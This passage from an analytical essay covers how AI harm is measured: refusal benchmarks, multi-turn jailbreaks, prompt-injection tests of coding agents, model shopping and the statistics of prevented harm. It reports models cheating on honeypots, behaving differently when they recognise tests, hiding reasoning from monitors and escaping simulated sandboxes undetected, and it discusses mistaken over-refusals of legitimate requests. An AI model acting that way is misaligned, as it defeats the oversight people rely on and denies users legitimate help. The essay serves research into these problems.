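- a 1 percent prevalence of jailbreak attempts of any kind, since they had no reliable figure for copyright alone
- a 0.6 percent failure rate on HarmBench's copyright prompts
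- a 0.2 percent chance that an infringement leads to litigation
- typical damages of $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper gives as roughly $10,000. But the damages figure is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, and an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread in the paper, the ordinary average is about thirteen times higher because of a few huge awards, and the liability comes to roughly $180,000 a year. The choice of average would then change the estimate more than a tenfold change in the model's failure rate would.

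Other kinds of harm have no such natural unit. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates advice on two seven-point scales, one for how likely it is to harm a particular user and one for how severe the harm would be. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets the highest likelihood rating. These scales can rank cases, but they can't supply the s in the formula because they don't show how many times worse a 7 is than a 1.

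### Answers that are no use

Some scorers, such as the one for ForbiddenQuestions, count almost any answer as a failure, even a useless one. StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to correct this. It scores refusals as zero and grades other responses on how specific and convincing they are. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make its answers worse, so earlier jailbreak success rates had exaggerated the danger.

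Later scoring methods go further in the same direction. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that some earlier judge models checked only whether a response was unsafe, while more recent ones also assess its relevance and usefulness. *FUSE* (2026) grades each answer to a hazardous request out of 25 on four qualities: how complete it is, whether someone could carry it out, whether the resources are accessible, and how far it goes beyond public sources. Refusals score zero, so its "expected harm" combines r with rough versions of u and d.

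Simply adding up such marks can mislead, however. A complete and practical answer that contained nothing beyond public sources would get 75 out of 100, but it would contribute zero in the formula above because it adds nothing to what the user could already find.

As with small models on AgentHarm, low harm scores can also come from incompetence, which tends to disappear as models improve. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), smaller models rarely gave harmful direct answers to requests in Lao and Haitian Creole. But only 65.5 percent of their responses to Lao requests and 54.1 percent to Haitian Creole requests were refusals, and some of the rest were harmless because the models couldn't understand or answer in the language. *LJ-Bench* (2026) found the opposite for Gemma-2B, a small Google model. It refused between 62.9 and 92.4 percent of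 the time, depending on the attack, but when an attack succeeded, the model's instructions could be as specific as those of larger models. Specific instructions can still be wrong, so this doesn't establish how usable they were.

Checking usefulness automatically is difficult. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested whether AI models could reliably judge what information remained in a biology answer after a safeguard had altered it. Across 7,200 judgments, no model met the accuracy standards set in advance. BioTIER doesn't attempt this task yet. Marshall and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of real-world uplift.

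If a new model refuses as often as its predecessor but gives more useful answers, its remaining failures are also more dangerous. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can't give the same assurance about today's models.

### Where refused users go

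A user who meets a refusal can try another model. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping" and point out that it requires no technical skill. On BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the risky prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent. DeepSeek's model alone usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and consulting five more models raised the total only to 388. Models also differ outside biology. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) found that the rate of harmful responses ranged from under 2 percent on the most resistant system to about two-thirds on the most permissive.

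Many of the permissive models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. The best open-weight model on BioTIER refused only 47.1 percent of risky prompts. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the refusal training. Getting every company to adopt the same rules, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, would therefore help most with models that stay on company servers.

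How much harm refusals prevent depends on whether users get answers elsewhere. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests, each of which would lead to 1 unit of harm if answered. If all 90 users give up, the refusals prevent 90 units. If 60 give up and 30 turn to another model whose answers are half as likely to lead to harm, those 30 cause 15 units on average, and the refusals prevent 75. If all 90 find an equally good model, the refusals prevent no harm.

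Nobody has good figures for how many users switch to another tool after a refusal, but the most dangerous users are probably the most likely to. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and that much of the risk comes from a few highly capable groups. Refusals could therefore stop most attempts at misuse while preventing a much smaller share of the harm.

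Anthropic describes a platform that deliberately used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Some of the research aimed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

Another of Anthropic's cases suggests that refusals can reduce harm even when the user finds a substitute. A researcher planning experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals worked for several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because filters blocked such work on the company's stronger models. These two models refused only 28.1 and 41.1 percent of risky prompts on BioTIER, respectively. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited, mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards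 here, but its estimate fits the two models' known weakness at expert biology.

Users can also divide a harmful task into requests that look innocent on their own. A benchmark that scores each request separately would count answering them as correct, and a survey of prevalence would count the requests as ordinary traffic. Anthropic found that a weapons group in Yemen had split its work on guidance software across many sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, and the group went on to test-fire a guided rocket, apparently without success. Linder and colleagues conclude that even a perfect policy for single requests needs additional controls that assess a user's requests together.

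### Persistence and detection

A user can also repeat the request to the same model. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 63 percent, by the same arithmetic as for Gray Swan's jailbreaks.

Attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be lower or higher. If a model averages 1 percent because it always answers one prompt in 100 and never answers the rest, sending the same randomly chosen prompt 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. Real models are less consistent. BioTIER's testers put every prompt to every model ten times. There were 10 prompts that all 52 models refused at least seven times, but only 4 that all of them refused every time. For the other 6, repeating the prompt got an answer from at least one model that usually refused.

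Attackers can also learn from each refusal and change their approach, which raises their chances on later attempts. Linder and colleagues show that three leading models refused a cybersecurity request but all accepted it when it had a different preamble. Sometimes an attacker only has to wait, because a model's refusal rate can fall over time. Marshall and colleagues retested models within a few months and found that GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent.

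On the other hand, a user who keeps trying gives the company more chances to notice and respond, and a refusal rate would not measure the effects of that response. Anthropic's filter stopped every exchange connected with one grant application, and that blocked request led the company to investigate the chikungunya work. The investigation uncovered the whole platform, and Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days but had to create new identities and rebuild part of the service, and Anthropic now knew what to look for.

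Detection depends on the company keeping and reviewing records. The Next Web reports that in the contractor episode, the setting that switched off the biology filters also switched off logging, so nobody saw the attempts a filter might have flagged.

Refusals are probably most effective against casual misuse. A person who asks for help with harassment on impulse may drop the idea when the chatbot declines, and may not know of a more permissive model. Anthropic observes that people who state a malicious purpose openly are often unsophisticated, and expects its safeguards to stop most of them. No one has a reliable count of how many people give up permanently, but even a modest share could matter for common harms such as fraud and harassment, where there are many offenders and most have limited skill. For rare, catastrophic harms, the case for refusals depends more on making misuse harder,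 slower and easier to detect, since a determined group is unlikely to stop at one refusal.

### The cost of refusing legitimate users

BioTIER also contains 144 harmless biology prompts, some of them close to the boundary of what is dangerous. Most models answered more than 98 percent of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing risky prompts, answered only 76.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7 percent. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated near the boundary, and they refused ordinary biology questions less often. Mahato found that Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0 percent of the legitimate questions in another dataset, compared with 23.7 percent on BioTIER, so the rate of mistaken refusals also depends on the choice of questions.

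Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals may affect legitimate users. Suppose that out of a million biology requests, 10 are dangerous and 10,000 are harmless ones like those in BioTIER. At Sonnet 4.6's refusal rates, the model would refuse about 10 dangerous requests and 2,370 harmless ones, or roughly 250 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. This could still be worthwhile if the dangerous requests might lead to an epidemic and a mistaken refusal delays a researcher by ten minutes, but not if the dangerous requests had little chance of causing harm.

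Stricter refusals don't always affect harmless requests this much. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts rose by 28 percentage points, its results on harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 points. But Mahato tested two filtering setups built around Claude Opus on 104 pairs of harmless and adversarial biology questions. Both intervened more often on the adversarial questions, but neither could keep its intervention rate on the harmless ones within a 20 percent limit.

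In cybersecurity, a mistaken refusal can cause harm. A request to scan a program for security flaws may come from an attacker or from the person responsible for fixing them, and refusing to help that person can leave the flaws in place. Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content, because attackers can lie about their purpose. Their framework considers how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful the attack could be and how much expertise the answer supplies. It weighs these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. The ratings for these factors are expert judgements that have not been checked against actual attacks. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework by the security company Irregular, warns that a highly restrictive policy would probably block many useful defensive requests.

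A fair comparison of two refusal policies would take the harm each prevents and subtract the benefits it loses, including the harm that legitimate users would have prevented. Developers could also vary the policy by user. Marshall and colleagues recommend refusing the most dangerous biology to almost everyone but opening less dangerous research topics to verified scientists. Anthropic has also concluded that a filter can't reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in advanced biology, and that only trusted-user programmes can offer such capabilities safely. Verification can fail, though, because people can share credentials and a genuine scientist can have harmful aims. It would also give one model several refusal rates, and the rate for anonymous users wouldn't measure what a verified user could obtain.

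## Do models behave in use as they do in tests?

In the formula for expected harm, the refusal rate is the rate at which a model refuses real users, but a benchmark measures only how often the model refused a list of prompts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows how much the two rates can differ. In spring 2026, GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots.

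After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a car bomb and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. The testers' prompts triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. The testers then got past the safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It does not disclose which chatbot gave which result.

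Testers succeeded against all four chatbots, but this doesn't show how often the chatbots fail, because each faced only one scenario and testers could keep trying for hours. Still, all four would have scored full marks on a benchmark made up of the requests they declined. Behaviour in use can differ from behaviour in tests for at least four reasons: real conversations run longer, real attackers adapt, products add tools and filters, and some models detect when they are being tested.

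### Longer conversations

About two-thirds of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on isolated exchanges. In a longer conversation, a language model bases each response on everything said so far, including its own earlier answers. A request it would refuse at the start may resemble the next step in a task it has already started if the request comes ten turns later.

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for attacking AI systems, tested jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, they succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent of the time in conversations of several turns. Repeated independent attempts at the baseline rate would take about 35 tries to reach 78.5 percent. Unless the conversations ran that long, gradually steering the model worked better than repeating the request.

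Cisco's security researchers used the same approach to ask 15 models from five companies about biological weapons. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and success rates across the 15 models ranged from 8 to 88 percent, The Next Web reports. Amy Chang, who leads the research, said that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. She is probably right, but the differences between models also matter, and a saturated single-turn benchmark would not show them.

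Both sets of testers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary long conversation drifts into harmful advice. Late in 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots through accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Across 18 scenarios, the simulated users were planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75 percent of responses gave actionable assistance and 12 percent discouraged violence.

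In the same months, three leading models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on HELM Safety's clearly unsafe requests. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different requests, sets of models and definitions of a bad answer. Individual products also varied widely around the average, with Claude and Snapchat's My AI refusing to help most of the time.

### Attackers who adapt

Human attackers study new defences, while a fixed list of attacks stays the same. Two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave very different results for this reason. The agent reads files and web pages and runs commands on the user's computer. This exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will read. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, Claude Code sends each action to a classifier, a model that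 blocks actions it rates as dangerous, instead of asking the user to approve each one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The testers counted an attack as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to irreversible actions that could harm the user, such as fraud or theft of sensitive data. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported attack success rates of 60 to 80 percent on a small sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the number of runs behind those rates.

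| Tester | Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 0.00% (0 of 720) |
| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic's latest models, no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |
| Rehberger | Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 |

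Chance can't explain the difference between the first and last rows. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would be below 0.42 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios, which raises the limit to 4.1 percent. Three successes in five runs are compatible with any rate from about 15 to 95 percent, and even the low end of that range is well above 4.1 percent.

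The two tests used different attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and every model in the comparison faced them for the first time. Rehberger designed an attack for Opus 5 in auto mode. The zero measures how well attacks made for another model carry over, while the 60 to 80 percent measures how reliably a working attack succeeds once someone has found it. Rehberger also cautions against treating results from the small samples as a general success rate. Estimating the rate for ordinary users would require knowing how many attackers put in similar effort and how soon the company blocks the attacks they find, which neither test measures.

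Defenders also adapt, so a score for a system they are still repairing goes out of date quickly. In a two-week pilot, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a separate set that the company had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before the comparison with Codex was public, and Anthropic notes that this could change the results.

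### The model and the product

Benchmarks often test a model without the product around it. The product's filters block some harmful outputs, but its tools give the model more ways to cause damage and attackers more ways to reach it. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate real-world harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results with and without Auto-review differ by a factor of about three, so a score for the less protected setting would exaggerate the risk to people who use the more protected one. The equivalent comparison for Claude is almost useless, because so few attacks worked on the models without the classifier that it had almost nothing to stop. Even this test did not cover complete products, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

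How an attack reaches the model can matter more than the filter. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic published a separate attack success rate for each surface, meaning each setting where outside material can reach the model. VentureBeat reports that these rates ranged from 0 to 78.6 percent. Few customers would face the average rate, since most use only some of the surfaces.

A filter's miss rate also depends on what it is tested on. Auto mode's classifier missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in a study with paid testers and 7 percent of Apollo's attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, cites Anthropic's figure of 17 percent for actions from real use. It found a significantly higher miss rate on tasks that were deliberately unclear about the limits of the user's permission, partly because auto mode did not check every kind of action. These figures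 may come from different versions of the classifier, so the test material may not fully explain the differences. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 percent as the miss rate in real use.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and changes its behaviour. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. The simplest way to detect it is to read the reasoning that many models write before they act and count remarks such as "this is probably a test". Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity. To find out whether recognition changes a score, they have to run the test with and without a cue that reveals it is a test.

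In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) tested two models on a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

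The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a second observation supports its result. On an unfinished benchmark of many honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, much of its advantage on the benchmark comes from recognising honeypots.

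In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models, acting as agents on long tasks, handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from production. All six succeeded less often in the tests than in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the objective of the evaluation changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a false objective changed it in the opposite direction. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective had the largest gaps between tests and production. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might work around a restriction that it would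 have respected when working for a customer.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because the line that peralice added said both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which comes close to revealing the objective. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it expects a test to reward than on whether it recognises one. Some tests would then make a model look better than it is and others worse, so no standard discount would correct both.

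It is also becoming harder to detect when a model recognizes a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

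*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how common such omissions are in ordinary use. But a model that can solve hard problems without written working could also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks about testing in models' written reasoning probably underestimates how often they recognise tests. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

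### Estimating behaviour in real use

Developers can avoid artificial prompts by replaying real ones, a method called simulated deployment. They take a sample of past conversations, cut each one off before the old model's response and have the new model respond instead. The prompts have the wording and prevalence of real use, and contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

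Replay works best for a single response. If the new model gives a different answer, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense, and the developer has to stop there or simulate the user. For an agent, the developer also has to reconstruct the files and websites it was using. Attackers in the recordings had adapted to the old model, so replay can underestimate what they would achieve against the new one with practice.

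After release, a developer can look for bad behaviour in live traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal use of its models. Probes screen the traffic, a model reviews it, an AI agent investigates, and people respond. OpenAI checks the monitors against recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

Converting alarms into a rate is difficult when bad behaviour is rare. For production traffic, Anthropic reported that its auto mode classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and missed 17 percent of dangerous ones. Suppose that 100 of every million actions are dangerous. The classifier would flag 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless actions. Analysts can correct for both kinds of error:

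True rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

With the correct error rates, the formula gives 100 dangerous actions per million. If the analysts put the false alarm rate at 0.39 percent instead of 0.40, the estimate rises to about 221. Because such a small error more than doubles the estimate, people need to check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged actions.

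Monitors can also miss a larger share of misbehavior as models improve. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments meant to confine them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the customer version may behave differently. Still, a developer that relied on a monitor like this would underestimate how often its models misbehave.

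Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, so developers have to extrapolate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, which lets its developer calculate the chance of a particular harmful response without waiting for it to occur. Suppose that in 1,000 sampled requests, this chance is above one in a million for 100 requests, above one in 100,000 for 10 and above one in 10,000 for one. Each tenfold rise in the chance of failure divides the number of requests by ten. If that pattern continues, a million requests should include about one with a failure chance above one in ten, roughly a thousand times the highest chance in the sample.

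Such a forecast depends heavily on the pattern among the rarest cases, where data is scarcest. If each tenfold rise cut the number of requests by a factor of 20 instead, the worst request in a million would have a failure chance of about 2 percent. A sample with one request in its top group can't distinguish the two patterns. The forecast also fails if people use the released model in ways the sample did not include.

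To learn how accurate its forecasts are, a developer would need to record a behaviour's predicted rate before release, measure its actual rate afterwards with the same scorer, and publish the difference. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in production.

Anthropic's figures on auto mode allow a rough comparison of this kind. In the study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers approved 86 percent of these commands, while the classifier let through 11 percent, about an eighth as many. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

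The study with paid testers correctly predicted the direction of the difference but suggested a gap of about eight to one, compared with 2.6 to one in real sessions. Part of the discrepancy arises because the study counted commands, the second analysis counted sessions, and a model graded the harm. The real users of the two modes probably also differed in ways that affected the results. Still, a developer relying on the study alone would have expected about three times the improvement seen in use.

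### An accurate forecast of behaviour

Even if a developer had predicted exactly how its chatbot would respond to GAO's testers, the prediction would not show whether the chatbot made an attack more likely. GAO notes that the information was not new, and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The time saved matters if planning time holds attackers back, but much less if they mainly lack materials, practical skill or the willingness to risk arrest.

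A forecast of how often a coding agent makes mistakes also leaves out how severe they are. On Anthropic's ten-point scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7. The harm from deleting those rows depends on whether the company kept a backup.

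## Why is prevented harm so hard to count?

The harm a safeguard prevents is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that happens with it. Nobody can observe both for the same people over the same months. If a chatbot refuses to write a fraudulent email and the user then defrauds nobody, the records look the same whether the refusal stopped the crime or the user lost interest.

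Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the problem. Y(1) is the harm a person suffers if a model is available, and Y(0) is the harm the same person suffers if it isn't. The model's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes happens. Researchers have to estimate the other from different people or a different time, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how comparable those people or times are.

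### Harm that would not otherwise have happened

Counterfactual harm is harm that would not have happened had the model, or its answer, been absent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave the idea a statistical definition. It compares an action with a default, such as giving no treatment, and counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default:

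Expected harm of an action = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action))

U measures how well things turn out for the person. Swapping the two terms gives the expected benefit, and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary average effect.

In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, half of whom would have recovered without treatment.

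| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

A chatbot that talks 40 people out of suicide and pushes 10 others into it leaves the same death toll as one that talks 30 people out of it and pushes nobody into it, so counting deaths doesn't reveal the difference between them.

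Even a randomised trial can't show exactly how many patients a treatment kills who would have lived without it. If a trial found 50 percent survival without treatment and 80 percent with either of two treatments, the share of all patients killed in this way by each treatment could be anywhere from zero to 20 percent. Richens and colleagues get exact figures only by assuming how each treatment works.

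Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that the definition can produce a circular ranking. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones, yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. They prefer to compare average outcomes, which a trial can estimate and which always produce a consistent ranking. Averages are enough to test whether higher benchmark scores go with less total harm, but not to support a company's claim that its chatbot harmed nobody.

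The choice of default also matters. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) objects that Richens and colleagues compare each action with a single default and recognise only "but-for" causes, meaning those without which the outcome would not have occurred. If any of six chatbots would have written the same fraud script, the victim would have lost the money even if the one that wrote it had refused, so that chatbot caused no harm under a but-for test.

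### Rare events need enormous samples

Suppose that one user in a million comes to serious harm through a model, and that a new safeguard halves the rate. A company could give the safeguard to a random group of users and compare them with an equal group without it. The number of users it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The answer is about 47 million users per group, enough to expect 47 harmful events in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. Smaller samples would too often produce a gap of that size by luck, or miss a real one.

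That is the easy case, in which every event comes to light and investigators can trace it to the model.

| Effect of the safeguard | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Halves a rate of 1 per million | 47 million |
| The same, but only a tenth of events come to light | 470 million |
| Cuts a rate of 1 per million by a tenth | 1.5 billion |
| Halves a rate of 1 per million, hidden among 1,000 similar events per million with other causes | 63 billion |

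The last row applies to anyone looking for an effect in total fraud or total suicides without knowing which cases involved AI, and no experiment could be large enough to detect that effect.

Harmful events also cluster, which makes these figures too optimistic. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied sexualised images of real people that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced in public threads. Nine users accounted for 20.3 percent of the 1,526 confirmed cases in the sample. A trial that happened to put most of those nine users in one group could find a difference between groups that the safeguard did not cause.

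Observing no harm only limits how high the true rate could be. If n independent users produce no harmful events, the upper limit is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A company with a million users and no observed harm can therefore rule out only rates above about three per million, which is three times the rate in the example.

There is no usable record of outcomes for catastrophes. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, but four years without one are, on their own, compatible with an annual chance of up to 53 percent. The reasons to think the chance is far lower come from other knowledge, such as how hard the laboratory work is. If a safeguard cut the annual chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, detecting the change would take roughly 2,300 years of observation with the safeguard and another 2,300 without it.

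### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses since 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) explains why its totals can't show a trend. The entries come from journalism, so striking events and topics already in the news are overrepresented. One entry may cover a single event or a series that a reporter combined into one story. Gradual harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, seldom appear because they don't happen on a particular day.

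*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) illustrates how the number of records can differ from the number of harmful events. Three of the records it examines concern ChatGPT and vulnerable users, but they cover only one death. Two of them, in different databases, describe the death of the same 16-year-old boy. The third describes a study in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers, so nobody was hurt.

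Counts of harm are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each product. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, most of which involve ChatGPT, and notes that this could reflect ChatGPT's market share. If a chatbot has 80 percent of the users and 80 percent of the reports, the reports give no reason to think it is more dangerous than its rivals. The start dates of the reported harms clustered in mid-2025, which could reflect a change in the products, the number of users or press attention. Deciding what to count is also hard. Two raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions, with a kappa of 0.52.

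The incident data establish that simple, single-purpose systems hurt people. Hoffmann also concludes from the data that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with how capable a model is. Testing that correlation requires rates of harm, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many people use each kind of system.

Companies hold many of the missing figures on how many people are at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to produce this estimate. The estimate doesn't measure harm, because people already in distress turn to chatbots for support and it doesn't include what happened to them afterwards. National suicide rates are also weak evidence of chatbots' effects, because they change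 for other reasons. The US rate rose 37 percent between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

Few researchers have tried to measure consequences. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reviewed 86 papers on how generative AI harms the information people rely on. Only nine claimed to measure an impact, and all nine used surveys or one-off laboratory experiments.

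### When a safeguard moves the harm

Comparing a model that has a safeguard with one that doesn't assumes that the safeguard affects only the first model. That assumption fails when attackers switch models. Suppose criminals use each of two models for 100 frauds a month, and a safeguard on the first stops 40 of its frauds. Ten of those never happen, and the other 30 move to the second model. The first model now accounts for 60 frauds and the second for 130. Comparing the two suggests that the safeguard prevented 70 frauds, but the total has fallen by only ten.

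Something like this happened with deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models built to depict real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation that found about 5,000 of them had moved to another site, Hugging Face. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues more generally that making one component, such as a model, less hazardous does not necessarily reduce harm, because harm arises from how the components interact.

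Better safeguards also tend to arrive with greater capability. If a new model answers half as many harmful requests as the last one but each answer is twice as useful, harm stays level and the safeguard appears to have done nothing, even though harm would have doubled without it. Companies also put their strictest filters on their most capable models, as Anthropic does for biology. Models with higher refusal rates may therefore also be more dangerous, much as patients in intensive care die more often than those on ordinary wards.

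### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Because total harm is so hard to count, many analysts ask only how much a model adds to the risk from tools people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this marginal risk central to the debate over open-weight models. In its six-step framework, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

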